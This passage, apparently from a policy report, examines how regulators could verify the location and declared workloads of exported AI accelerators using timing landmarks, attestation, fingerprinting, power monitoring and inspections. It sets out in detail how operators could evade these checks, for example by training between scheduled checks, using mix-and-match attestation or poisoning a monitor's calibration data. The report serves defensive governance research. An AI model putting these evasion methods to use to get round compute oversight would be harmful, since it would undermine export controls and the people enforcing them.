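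The seller's and buyer's signatures on a sale wouldn't always be independent. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people at the manufacturer and executives of the buyer prepared false records together. If so, a register based on those records would have been wrong even with both signatures. The regulator has to treat a seller and buyer who profit from the same sale as one failure domain, and confirm the entry with a timed reply or an inspection.

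The government should still hold the combined register, or at least a full copy, because the regulator has to compare records from competing companies. It would only have to store and compare the entries, which is cheaper than collecting them. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology, so a register that depended on its staff to enter every chip would probably fall behind.

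### Registering chips that are already in use

A new register would be missing many chips at first, because companies have already sold and resold huge numbers of them. Chip makers' databases could help fill the gap. If the regulator started with every key that Nvidia had recorded, smuggled chips would be on the list from the first day and would stand out because nobody claimed them. However, chips owned by honest companies that had never heard of the register would also be unclaimed, so the regulator would have to give owners time to respond before treating unclaimed chips as suspicious.

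Rival states would have more trouble agreeing on a starting point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first locating the chips and then monitoring them continuously. For the first step, states could declare their chips and let inspectors check, or allow monitoring at chip factories. Factory monitoring gives a count that doesn't rely on the owner's declaration, but it misses chips that left the factory before the agreement.

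Scher and Thiergart also describe a version that needs no keys. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed any. These inspections could begin immediately, but states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Timing requires less access and can reveal only a chip's approximate location, though Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on timing.

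### How chips store their keys

A chip maker can write a secret into each chip at the factory, or the chip can generate its own. Rezabek and colleagues compare several designs for general-purpose processors. Intel injects a key during manufacturing, and AMD permanently writes a unique secret into each chip's hardware. Customers have to trust that Intel has erased its copy and that AMD keeps its records secure. A thief who stole such records could impersonate chips without touching them, so it is safer for each accelerator to generate its own key and send only the public half to the register.

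Where the chip stores its key also matters. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's public documents say that its key is on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The operator can't easily separate a key stored there from the accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing a location key in a trusted platform module or something similar, but these modules are often separate chips on the circuit board. If an accelerator's key were in a separate module, the operator might be able to leave the module in Johor and send the accelerator to Shenzhen without reading the key.

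Even a key on the die isn't completely safe. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation secrets from confidential-computing hardware. Rezabek and colleagues regard such attacks as an inherent limit of hardware on Earth that a software fix wouldn't remove. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia didn't design its confidential-computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

How much key extraction helps a smuggler depends on how long each key takes to extract and whether the chip survives. Suppose a specialist laboratory needs a week to extract one key without ruining the accelerator. Extracting keys from 10,000 chips would take it about 190 years, so the smuggler would probably look for another method. But if breaking one chip revealed a secret that many chips shared, or if extraction took only a few minutes per chip, the smuggler could copy thousands of keys, and timing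 would no longer show where any of those accelerators were. Tests of key storage should therefore measure the time and damage per chip, as well as whether an attack is possible.

Tamper-resistant enclosures could raise that cost. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. In 2024 they thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. The company in Johor would have to allow the installation, and the regulator would have to confirm that each accelerator was fitted before its key leaked.

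### Recognising a GPU without its key

Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program checks the GPU itself by making many of its processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it read, which shows when it got its turn, and the combined results form the GPU's fingerprint.

If a GPU always gave the same fingerprint, its operator could save that fingerprint and replay it to impersonate the GPU. The program therefore takes a number called a seed, which determines which threads take part in the race and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the GPU goes on sale, the registrar runs the program with many secret seeds and saves the fingerprints. Later, a verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the fingerprint it receives with the saved one.

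Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Eight runs from each set of ten served as the registered fingerprints, and they compared the other two with the whole register to find the closest match:

| Method | GPUs correctly identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One new run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
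| The better match from two new runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A further test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for a small test, but the regulator's task is harder. Every GPU in the test was also in the register, so each had a correct match. An unregistered GPU would have a closest match too. To reject it, the regulator would need to set a limit on how much two fingerprints can differ and still count as the same chip. Tee and Happel found that repeated runs on one GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some registered chips.

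The fingerprints might also change with age, temperature or rough handling in transit, which Tee and Happel haven't tested. *DRAWN APART*, a paper on recognising web users' devices by their GPUs, notes that the fingerprints used for online tracking tend to change until they resemble those of other devices. Many of those changes come from software, so a registered accelerator's fingerprint might be more stable, but confirming that would take years of testing.

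Registration would also take a long time. The regulator can safely use each seed only once, so one check a day for five years requires 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording them all would occupy each GPU for almost 12 hours. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

The list of seeds and fingerprints would also have to stay secret. Unlike a register of public keys, which can't be used to forge signatures, it contains the correct replies. If three verifiers shared one list and the operator bribed one of them, a computer in Johor could look up every answer. Each verifier would therefore need its own seeds, which would increase registration time to about 35 hours per GPU if all three checked daily.

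An operator might learn to predict a fingerprint without the chip, which would defeat the method. Tee and Happel say that ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method, ideally with help from people who know the GPUs' internal design. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who can imitate one might still fail another.

For now, fingerprints look more useful to an inspector than to a distant landmark, because the program's long running time doesn't matter when the inspector is standing next to the GPU. If the operator had copied the accelerator's key into another H200, the signature would be correct but the fingerprint should be wrong.

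### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random returns, which would let BIS check chips without an inspector having to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came, BIS would investigate or send someone to the site.

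They expect this to cost data centres little, since technicians already replace failed GPUs. BIS could also keep spare chips to lend to owners during the check. But to detect a small amount of smuggling, it would have to ask for quite a few chips. These are the chances that BIS would pick at least one missing chip from the company in Johor, which should have 2,000:

| Chips sent to Shenzhen | 2 requests | 10 requests | 50 requests |
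|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 10% | 40% | 93% |
| 400 (20%) | 36% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

Ten requests a year would roughly double the number of chips the company normally replaces. That is probably still manageable for a company with 2,000 chips, but it is more than the "small fraction" of extra work that Avellar and Grunewald expect.

BIS might pick a missing chip and still not notice that it's gone. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an operator might have time to remove the chip from its server, fly it back and deliver it before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. But an operator could still bring the chip to Johor by hand and then call the courier.

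A timed challenge would help. As soon as BIS requested a chip, the landmarks could check that its key was still responding from near Johor. An operator who had moved the chip could pass only with a copy of the key in Johor and enough time to bring the chip back. Requesting several chips at once would make that harder, especially with a deadline of a few hours for sites close to an embassy. When a chip arrived, staff could look for damage from an attempt to extract its key.

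Embassy staff would also have to check that they had received the right chip, because an operator could put the requested serial number on a different GPU or send a replica. Embassies would need secure storage, trained staff and a server to power on the chip and request a signature. Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Even there, BIS could ask only for chips in the registry, so it would still need to count the chips that manufacturers had produced.

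## Tying the location to a declared workload

Even if the register is correct, the device key is safe inside its chip, and all three servers' measurements place the accelerator in Johor, the company can still rent it to a prohibited customer in Shenzhen, who sends jobs over the internet. A round trip through straight fibre takes about 26 milliseconds, a delay that would expose a relay but hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks.

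Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its users and their purpose as separate checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that US export controls assume someone can stop restricted customers from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud, but don't provide a way to do it. The regulator needs evidence about software and customers, and has to know that this evidence comes from the accelerator it has located.

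### One session for both kinds of evidence

An attestation is too slow to time, so the accelerator signs its software report first and uses a temporary key to tie the timed reply to it. With the three servers around Johor, the exchange would go like this:

1. Each server sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator combines the three into one session number.
2. The accelerator creates a temporary key. It then uses its device key to sign a report containing the session number, a measurement of its software and the public half of the temporary key. Nobody times this step.
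3. Each server checks the device key against the register, the measurement against a list of approved software, and the session number against the random number it sent.
4. Each server sends a second random number and starts its clock. The accelerator signs the number with the temporary key, and the server stops its clock when the reply arrives.
5. Each server signs an endorsement that contains the device key, the software measurement, the session number and the round-trip time.

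With f = 1, the regulator accepts the result if two endorsements agree on the first three items and both times are short enough to rule out China. The servers need a second random number because a chip in Shenzhen could already have signed the session number.

The temporary key must stay inside the accelerator, and the accelerator must erase it whenever the software changes. Current accelerators would probably need new firmware to do this. If the regulator leaves out any of these links, the operator can combine genuine pieces of evidence into a false picture:

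| Missing link | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| A fresh number in the software report | Send a report it saved last month |
| A temporary key that the device key has signed | Have one chip answer the timed challenge and another send the software report |
| Erasing the temporary key when the software changes | Load the declared software for the report, then replace it before the timed reply |

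*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by Space Fabric's lead author, calls the second trick a "mix-and-match" attack. A chip in Johor that is secretly training a model could answer the timed challenge while a chip elsewhere reports that it is running the declared software. Using the same random number for the timed challenge and the software report doesn't prevent this, because the operator can pass the number to both chips. Matching software measurements don't help either, since two machines with the same software produce the same measurement.

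### What a software measurement leaves out

A measurement is a hash of software, usually taken as the software loads. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide says that someone with a signed report from one of its processors can check that a genuine Intel chip produced it, that the security components are up to date, that the measurements are as expected, and that the report contains the data the caller supplied. Here, the caller would supply the session number and temporary key.

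On a GPU server, the evidence comes from two chips. The accelerator reports on its firmware, its driver, and whether its confidential-computing mode is on. The server's CPU measures the software image. The regulator also has to link these two reports, or the operator could pair an accelerator in Johor with a CPU elsewhere.

| Question | Can attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with approved firmware? | Yes |
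| Is confidential-computing mode on? | Yes |
| Which software image started? | Yes, if the CPU and accelerator reports are linked |
| Is the job a training run? | Only if the image can do nothing but train, or can't train at all |
| How large is the job? | No, a report covers one machine at one time |
| Who is the job for? | No |

The same general-purpose AI software can train a model or run a finished one, so a measurement of the software doesn't show which it is doing. Confidential computing can make it harder to tell, because it hides a customer's data and programs from the machine's owner, so the company in Johor might not know what its customer is doing.

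### A cluster that trains between checks

Suppose the company declares that its 2,000 accelerators only run inference, meaning they use finished models to answer requests. The regulator checks them at nine every morning.

| Time | What the accelerators do | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | Stop training and load the declared software | Nothing |
| 9:00 | Send software reports and timed replies | The declared software is running near Singapore |
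| 9:10 | Restart and go back to training | Nothing until the next morning |

Every reply is true. If each accelerator performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster can do about 7 × 10²² operations between checks. At that rate, it would take about five months to reach 10²⁵. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than that many operations.

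Checking at random times would help, because if reloading the declared software takes five minutes and the regulator allows two minutes for the report, an accelerator that is training will miss the deadline. The regulator could also have each accelerator sign a short message with its temporary key every minute. Because changing the software erases the key, an unbroken series of messages would show that the declared software had stayed in place all day.

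Neither measure works if the declared software can also train, because the operator can then train without changing it. The regulator would have to approve only software that can do nothing but inference, and make sure customers couldn't load their own code. That might suit a company that serves one chatbot, but not a cloud company whose customers rent accelerators to run whatever they like.

### Measuring the current instead

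Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that doesn't rely on anything the chip signs. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 measured its current. A detection program was trained on the pattern of current during declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and raised an alarm when the current stopped matching that pattern.

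The program detected all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest burst lasted about 5 seconds. If this result carried over to a real data centre, the program would probably detect the Johor cluster's training almost immediately.

The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 2,000 accelerators would produce about 227 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy accelerators could be higher, because less than half an hour of the test was declared inference and the rest was idle time.

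Someone could also tamper with the recordings of declared work. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 recordings of training made the monitor miss the hidden run that most resembled inference, without raising more false alarms. The monitor still detected over 99% of ordinary training, so a test with an ordinary training run wouldn't have revealed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and test the monitor with training that closely resembles inference. They would also need recordings from several days, because with recordings from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

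The test used a small model on one GPU, and the hidden training didn't adapt to the detector. Kimpson also didn't test a disguised form of light fine-tuning that had cut detection to 43% in one earlier study and to between 48% and 88% in another. An additional test in the second study restored detection to at least 98%.

A meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied this approach with simulated power data because they had no real measurements. Their method detected training hidden in declared inference, but it still needs testing in a working data centre.

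### Binding a workload to a data centre

*Proof of Cloud* proposes a different way to show where software is running. Its protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), is for customers who trust a cloud company's buildings but not the software on its servers. It combines an attestation from the CPU with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in the server. In the stronger version, the customer's software runs on a dedicated server:

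1. As the server starts, the TPM records measurements of the software that will manage the machine.
2. That software includes a virtual TPM, which creates a signing key that works only while the recorded measurements match approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The customer's protected software includes a hash of the key in its own attestation.
4. The customer checks that both attestations are fresh, that they refer to the same key, and that their software measurements agree.
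5. A certificate from the cloud company shows that the physical TPM belongs to a server in one of its data centres.

Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud with Intel processors. They proved that it prevents mix-and-match attacks by someone who controls all the server's software but can't touch the hardware. The prototype covers only the CPU, so a regulator would still have to link the accelerator to the CPU.

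DCEA takes the location from the cloud company's certificate and doesn't time anything. The protocol assumes that the company issues certificates correctly, doesn't tamper with its servers, and clears their keys if they leave the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers from Google, but a smuggler's shell company in Malaysia that ran its own data centre would be certifying itself, with no reputation to protect.

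They also suggest that an outside authority could certify servers on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures. This would suit export control better, with the regulator's inspectors as the authority.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular server platform belongs to a named owner. Someone checking an attestation from that platform can look for an endorsement with the same identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that the signer is the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel. Whoever relies on an endorsement has to decide whether to trust its signer.

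An endorsement can outlast the ownership it describes. Intel's software makes it valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to cancel a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and resetting a server when it changes hands, which gives the server a new identifier. But a smuggler who bought a server from the company in Johor could skip the reset, and the old endorsement would still name the company. *Mind the Gap*, a Flashbots forum post, presents POE as an answer to physical attacks, but POE helps only if the named owner wouldn't carry out such an attack.

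| | What it shows | Who has to be honest | Does it work if the data-centre owner cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Which software is running on a certified server | CPU maker, TPM maker and data-centre owner | No, unless an outsider certifies and seals the server |
| POE | Who owns the server | CPU maker and whoever signs the endorsement | Only if an independent signer keeps it up to date |
| Verifier quorum | How far away the device key can be | Chip maker and all but f of the verifiers | Yes, if the key stays in the chip |

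A regulator could use the quorum for location, an endorsement for ownership and DCEA's linked keys for software. It could also require several independent signers to endorse the same owner, but if they all relied on the same forged sales contract, they would all endorse the wrong owner.

### What proposals for AI agreements add

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They divide verification into four tasks:

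- confirm that declared work happened as described;
- confirm that this work follows the rules;
- confirm that known data centres aren't doing other large-scale work;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

Location checks help mainly with the last task, by showing that chips haven't been moved to an undeclared site. For all four tasks, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to cover all four tasks on its own.

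The chip layer would go beyond today's attestation by having each accelerator sign certificates that record which code and data produced a model. Secure firmware would stop the operator from skipping or deleting any certificates. A limited version exists, but a complete one would have to recognise models and data that the operator had disguised. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

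For the third task, Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for a data centre's chip-hours. The data centre logs all its work, and inspectors rerun samples on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. The 2,000 accelerators in Johor have 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed 1.3 million of them, the remaining 140,000 would be enough for about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the EU threshold. The main difficulty is building a computing centre that two rival states both trust.

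Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users but would be too slow to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a hash and time for all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched that record. This method doesn't rely on the accelerators' attestation, but the verifier must find and monitor every connection.

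For export control, Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which auditors check how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. These could help with the customer in Shenzhen, whom neither timing nor attestation can identify. A customer could still hide behind a shell company or split its work among several cloud companies.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. These are some of the estimates from the different proposals:

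| Mechanism | What it could reveal | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours each customer used | Deployable now (Ansari) |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term (Ansari) |
| Compute provisioning audits | Capacity supplied to each customer | New, possible in about a year, medium effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is training | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, near-term against a cheat (Ansari) |
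| Power monitoring | Large computing jobs | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari) |
| Counters inside the chip | Number of operations performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) |

The methods ready now mostly depend on records from a cooperative cloud company. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied still need years of research, though inspectors with more access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

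### What a quorum can add

If one official could approve software alone, someone might bribe them to approve a program that secretly trains models. Requiring a quorum of f + 1 reviewers to sign each approval means that at least one honest reviewer has examined the software, if at most f are dishonest. Several verifiers can also compare and save the reports they receive, so the operator can't show different software to different verifiers or later deny what it sent.

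Adding verifiers doesn't make the attestation more reliable. Each landmark measures distance separately, but all honest verifiers check the same signature against the same certificates, so they would all accept a forgery that passes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers showed in autumn 2025 that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations that pass Intel's standard checks.

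DCEA relies on the CPU maker to vouch for the software and the cloud company to vouch for the building, so neither can correct the other's errors, and this problem remains. Space Fabric, described by Rezabek and colleagues, comes closer to solving it by requiring security chips from two makers to sign the same attestation, but an accelerator's attestation normally depends on one maker.

Baker and colleagues' layers are more independent of one another. Suppose a regulator used attestation, current sensors and network recorders, and each could confirm on its own that the Johor cluster only ran inference. If at most one of the three could fail, requiring two to agree would be safe, as it is with three landmarks. The operator would have to defeat two systems that work in different ways.

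None of the three can yet do this reliably against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many employees knew about the hidden training and how loyal they were to the company.

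## Setting alarm thresholds and following up failures

An accelerator that fails a location check may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor with a poor internet connection. The regulator can't send an inspector every time a reply is slow, so it needs a routine for deciding which failures to pursue:

| Result of the check | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| At least f + 1 discs miss every restricted country | The chip is outside those countries, or someone has copied its key | Pass |
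| Correct signature, but slow replies | Congestion, an indirect route, or a chip elsewhere | Retry within the hour |
| Still slow after several retries | A poor connection, or a chip elsewhere | Ask the owner to explain, and measure from a closer landmark |
| No reply | An outage, a chip in storage, or a chip in China | Look for a reason in the register and set a deadline |
| Quick replies from two places too far apart | A copied key, or a lying verifier | Inspect both places and audit the verifiers |

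The regulator also has to decide how much uncertainty to accept about the accelerator's location, measured as the farthest it could be from its declared site. The natural threshold is the distance from the site to the nearest restricted territory, which is about 1,950 km for Johor and 150 km for the site in northern Vietnam. A single threshold for all sites works less well. In the field tests of *BFT-PoLoc*, a threshold of 1,500 km accepted 10% of the devices that falsely claimed to be in the United States, because a device in Mexico or Canada can be within 1,500 km of an American city.

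### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a million accelerators answer the regulator's checks, and 1% of them are really in a restricted country. With the error rates from those field tests, the regulator would get these alarms:

| Threshold and number of verifiers | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, 450 verifiers | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
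| 1,500 km, 450 verifiers | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1,000 km, 37 verifiers | 10,000 | 148,500 | 6% |
| 1,000 km, 22 verifiers | 10,000 | 198,000 | 5% |

False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 99 honest chips for every diverted one. Let q be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, d the share of diverted chips that the check flags, and a the share of honest chips that it flags. Then:

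share of alarms that are real = qd / (qd + (1 − q)a)

With the 1,000 km threshold and 450 verifiers, the detection rate d is 1 and the false alarm rate a is 0.05. About half the alarms would be real if smugglers had diverted 5% of the chips, but only 2% if they had diverted one chip in a thousand.

A regulator can find fewer diverted chips with a stricter threshold. Suppose it has enough staff to investigate 5,000 alarms and picks them at random. It would find about 840 diverted chips with the 1,000 km threshold and about 1,560 with the 1,500 km threshold, even though the looser threshold never flags 1,000 of the diverted chips.

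The task is easier than these totals suggest, because the 2,000 accelerators in Johor share a building and an internet connection and would usually fail together. If every site had 2,000 chips, the 49,500 false alarms would come from about 25 sites. The shared connection also helps the regulator distinguish between the two explanations for a slow reply. If 1,900 chips reply quickly and 100 are slow, the connection is probably fine and the regulator should ask about the 100.

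The error rates are rough. Volunteers hosted the probes in the field tests, and a data centre should have a better connection than most volunteers, but the probes didn't have to sign anything. The 1,000 km threshold caught all 206 false claims, but a check that misses 1.4% of false claims would still catch 206 in a row about one time in 20. In the example, a 1.4% miss rate would mean about 140 missed chips.

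The 1% is also only an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For that to be 1% of the world total, the total would have to be 66 million, far more than existed at the time, so smugglers have probably diverted more than 1%. But a smuggler who knows that a chip will fail has no reason to let it reply. Most diverted chips would therefore not reply at all, and the share of real alarms among slow replies could be even lower than in the table.

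### Retries and a larger f

Retrying helps if congestion caused the failure. If each honest chip had an independent 5% chance of failing each test, about 2,500 of the 990,000 would fail twice in a row and about 120 would fail three times in a row.

Some honest devices fail every time, though, like the few in the field tests with poor internet connections. If poor connections caused four-fifths of the 49,500 false alarms, about 39,600 would remain after any number of retries. At such a site, the regulator could rent a landmark from the site's internet provider, ask the owner to pay for a more direct connection, or rely on inspections instead of timing.

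The regulator should finish any retries within about an hour. A chip that is still in Shenzhen can't pass a retry, because its replies can't travel faster than light, but a longer delay could give its owner time to fly it back.

Allowing for more lying verifiers also produces more false alarms. Suppose five landmarks are close to each site, all of them are honest, and each has a 90% chance of getting a reply quick enough to rule out China:

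| Liars allowed for (f) | Quick replies required | Honest chips that fail, out of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 10 |
| 1 | 2 | about 460 |
| 2 | 3 | about 8,500 |

This assumes that the landmarks fail independently, which they won't if they reach the site through the same poor connection. *BFT-PoLoc* reports an error rate of 12% when 2% of the verifiers may lie. If that is the share of honest devices rejected, as seems likely, the false alarms in the first example would rise from 49,500 to 118,800. A regulator that sets f higher than necessary will spend much of its inspection budget on honest companies.

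### When a chip doesn't answer

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A chip in storage can't answer a ping, so if the regulator treated silence as evidence of smuggling, this stockpile alone would raise about 12 times as many alarms as the 49,500 above. But if the regulator ignored silence, a smuggler could escape the checks by unplugging the chips.

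The regulator can avoid both problems by accepting silence only for a limited time and for a reason it can check:

- If a chip is in transit, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report should match the register. The chip has to answer within a few days of delivery.
- If it is in storage, the owner has to plug in a random sample whenever the regulator asks.
- If it is on a network with no internet connection, inspectors can visit. The CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits as the option for such data centres. The inspectors could bring a verifier and time the chips from inside the building.
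- If there is an outage, other customers of the same internet provider should be offline too.

When many sites stop responding at once, the likely cause is a broken cable or a fault in the landmarks. It could also be an attack on the landmarks, perhaps by a smuggler who wants time to move chips. The regulator should repeat the missed checks as soon as the connection returns and inspect the sites that are slow to respond again.

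### What CSET's study found

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, the CSET researchers compared five categories of methods. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the rejected methods all fell short on security, and that some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. One rejected method estimates a chip's location from the networks it connects to, which an operator can disguise by sending the chip's traffic through another country. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

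They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips inspections and timing would each detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more per dollar than timing did. Timing is therefore the better choice for routine checks, but inspectors can still find chips that never answer. Feldgoise describes inspections as a useful supplement, especially when timing results look suspicious.

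He also says that timing has serious limitations. Commentary on the study mentions several of them:

- Some controlled chips have no secure enclave, and therefore no protected key for signing replies, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).
- Chips can lose their connection, which the study acknowledges.
- The location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

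An accuracy of 32 km is ample for Johor, which is nearly 2,000 km from China. A strict 32 km limit may be hard to achieve, because at light speed the signed reply would have to arrive within about 0.2 milliseconds unless the landmark subtracted an estimate of the signing time.

Feldgoise doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling completely. He thinks location checks can give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, though he doesn't think anyone can know how much smuggling they would deter. By that standard, a check that misses some chips can still be worthwhile if it exposes large smuggling rings.

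### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET assumes between 39 and 500 landmarks, according to the R Street Institute. Spread across a million chips, which can cost $30,000 each, the highest network estimate comes to $12.50 per chip per year.

Tripling the whole network to allow for one dishonest verifier near each site would cost up to $37.5 million a year. That would be about 8% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027, though chip makers could pay instead.

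Following up false alarms might cost more than the network. If each of the 49,500 took $1,000 of staff time, the total would be almost $50 million. Grouping them into 25 sites would cost much less, so how the regulator organises follow-up may affect the budget more than the number of landmarks does.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia privately responding to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review story relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

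Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence than either statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records feed into BIS audits. Collecting location data from that many chips is therefore feasible. But Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for its plan to make the software compulsory for newer cloud firms outside the United States. Nobody has publicly tested the software against an operator who is trying to cheat, so the word "untested" is still fair in that sense.

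CSET's range of 39 to 500 servers is modest, and a regulator can rent a server in Singapore without a treaty. Tech Policy Press argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, but this objection is stronger for inspections, which need the host country's permission.

### Would it make chips easier to attack?

CSET considered adding the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. It chose firmware as a compromise, because software is the cheapest but least secure option, and new hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that location checks would create two new targets for attackers. One is the secure enclave inside the chip, because a network path into it could expose the data it is supposed to protect.

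The enclave doesn't need its own network connection, because the server can pass along the random number and return the signature, much as it already does for attestation. Avellar and Grunewald propose an interface that handles only this exchange. New firmware can still contain mistakes, so the chip maker should keep the added code short and let outsiders test it before release.

R Street also warns that attackers could flood the landmark network with traffic or mislead it by delaying messages. Both attacks would make chips fail the check even when they are where their owners say they are, but neither could make a chip in Shenzhen appear closer to Singapore than it is. If a regulator punished every failure automatically, attackers could choose which companies were punished.

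R Street also suggests that smugglers could keep chips in areas where the location estimate is ambiguous. That would fool a regulator who accepted the most likely location. It wouldn't work if the regulator required f + 1 discs to rule out every restricted country, because an ambiguous result would then count as a failure.

### Privacy and burden on buyers

John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, thinks many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), he also argues that making American AI harder to get gives people in China more reason to invest in their own.

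A signed reply to a random number contains none of the customer's data, and the distance bound usually covers an area hundreds of kilometres wide. The register is more sensitive because it lists each chip's owner and declared site. The choice of software also matters, since Fleet Intelligence monitors GPU health as well, which a location check doesn't need to do. A regulator concerned about privacy could limit the landmarks to the public key, the signature and the time, and keep owners' names in a separate database.

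Whether buyers would go elsewhere is harder to judge. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approved. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now face another layer of compliance. One seller's view is weak evidence, but it suggests some buyers would accept location checks in return for easier licensing.

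### China's suspicion of backdoors

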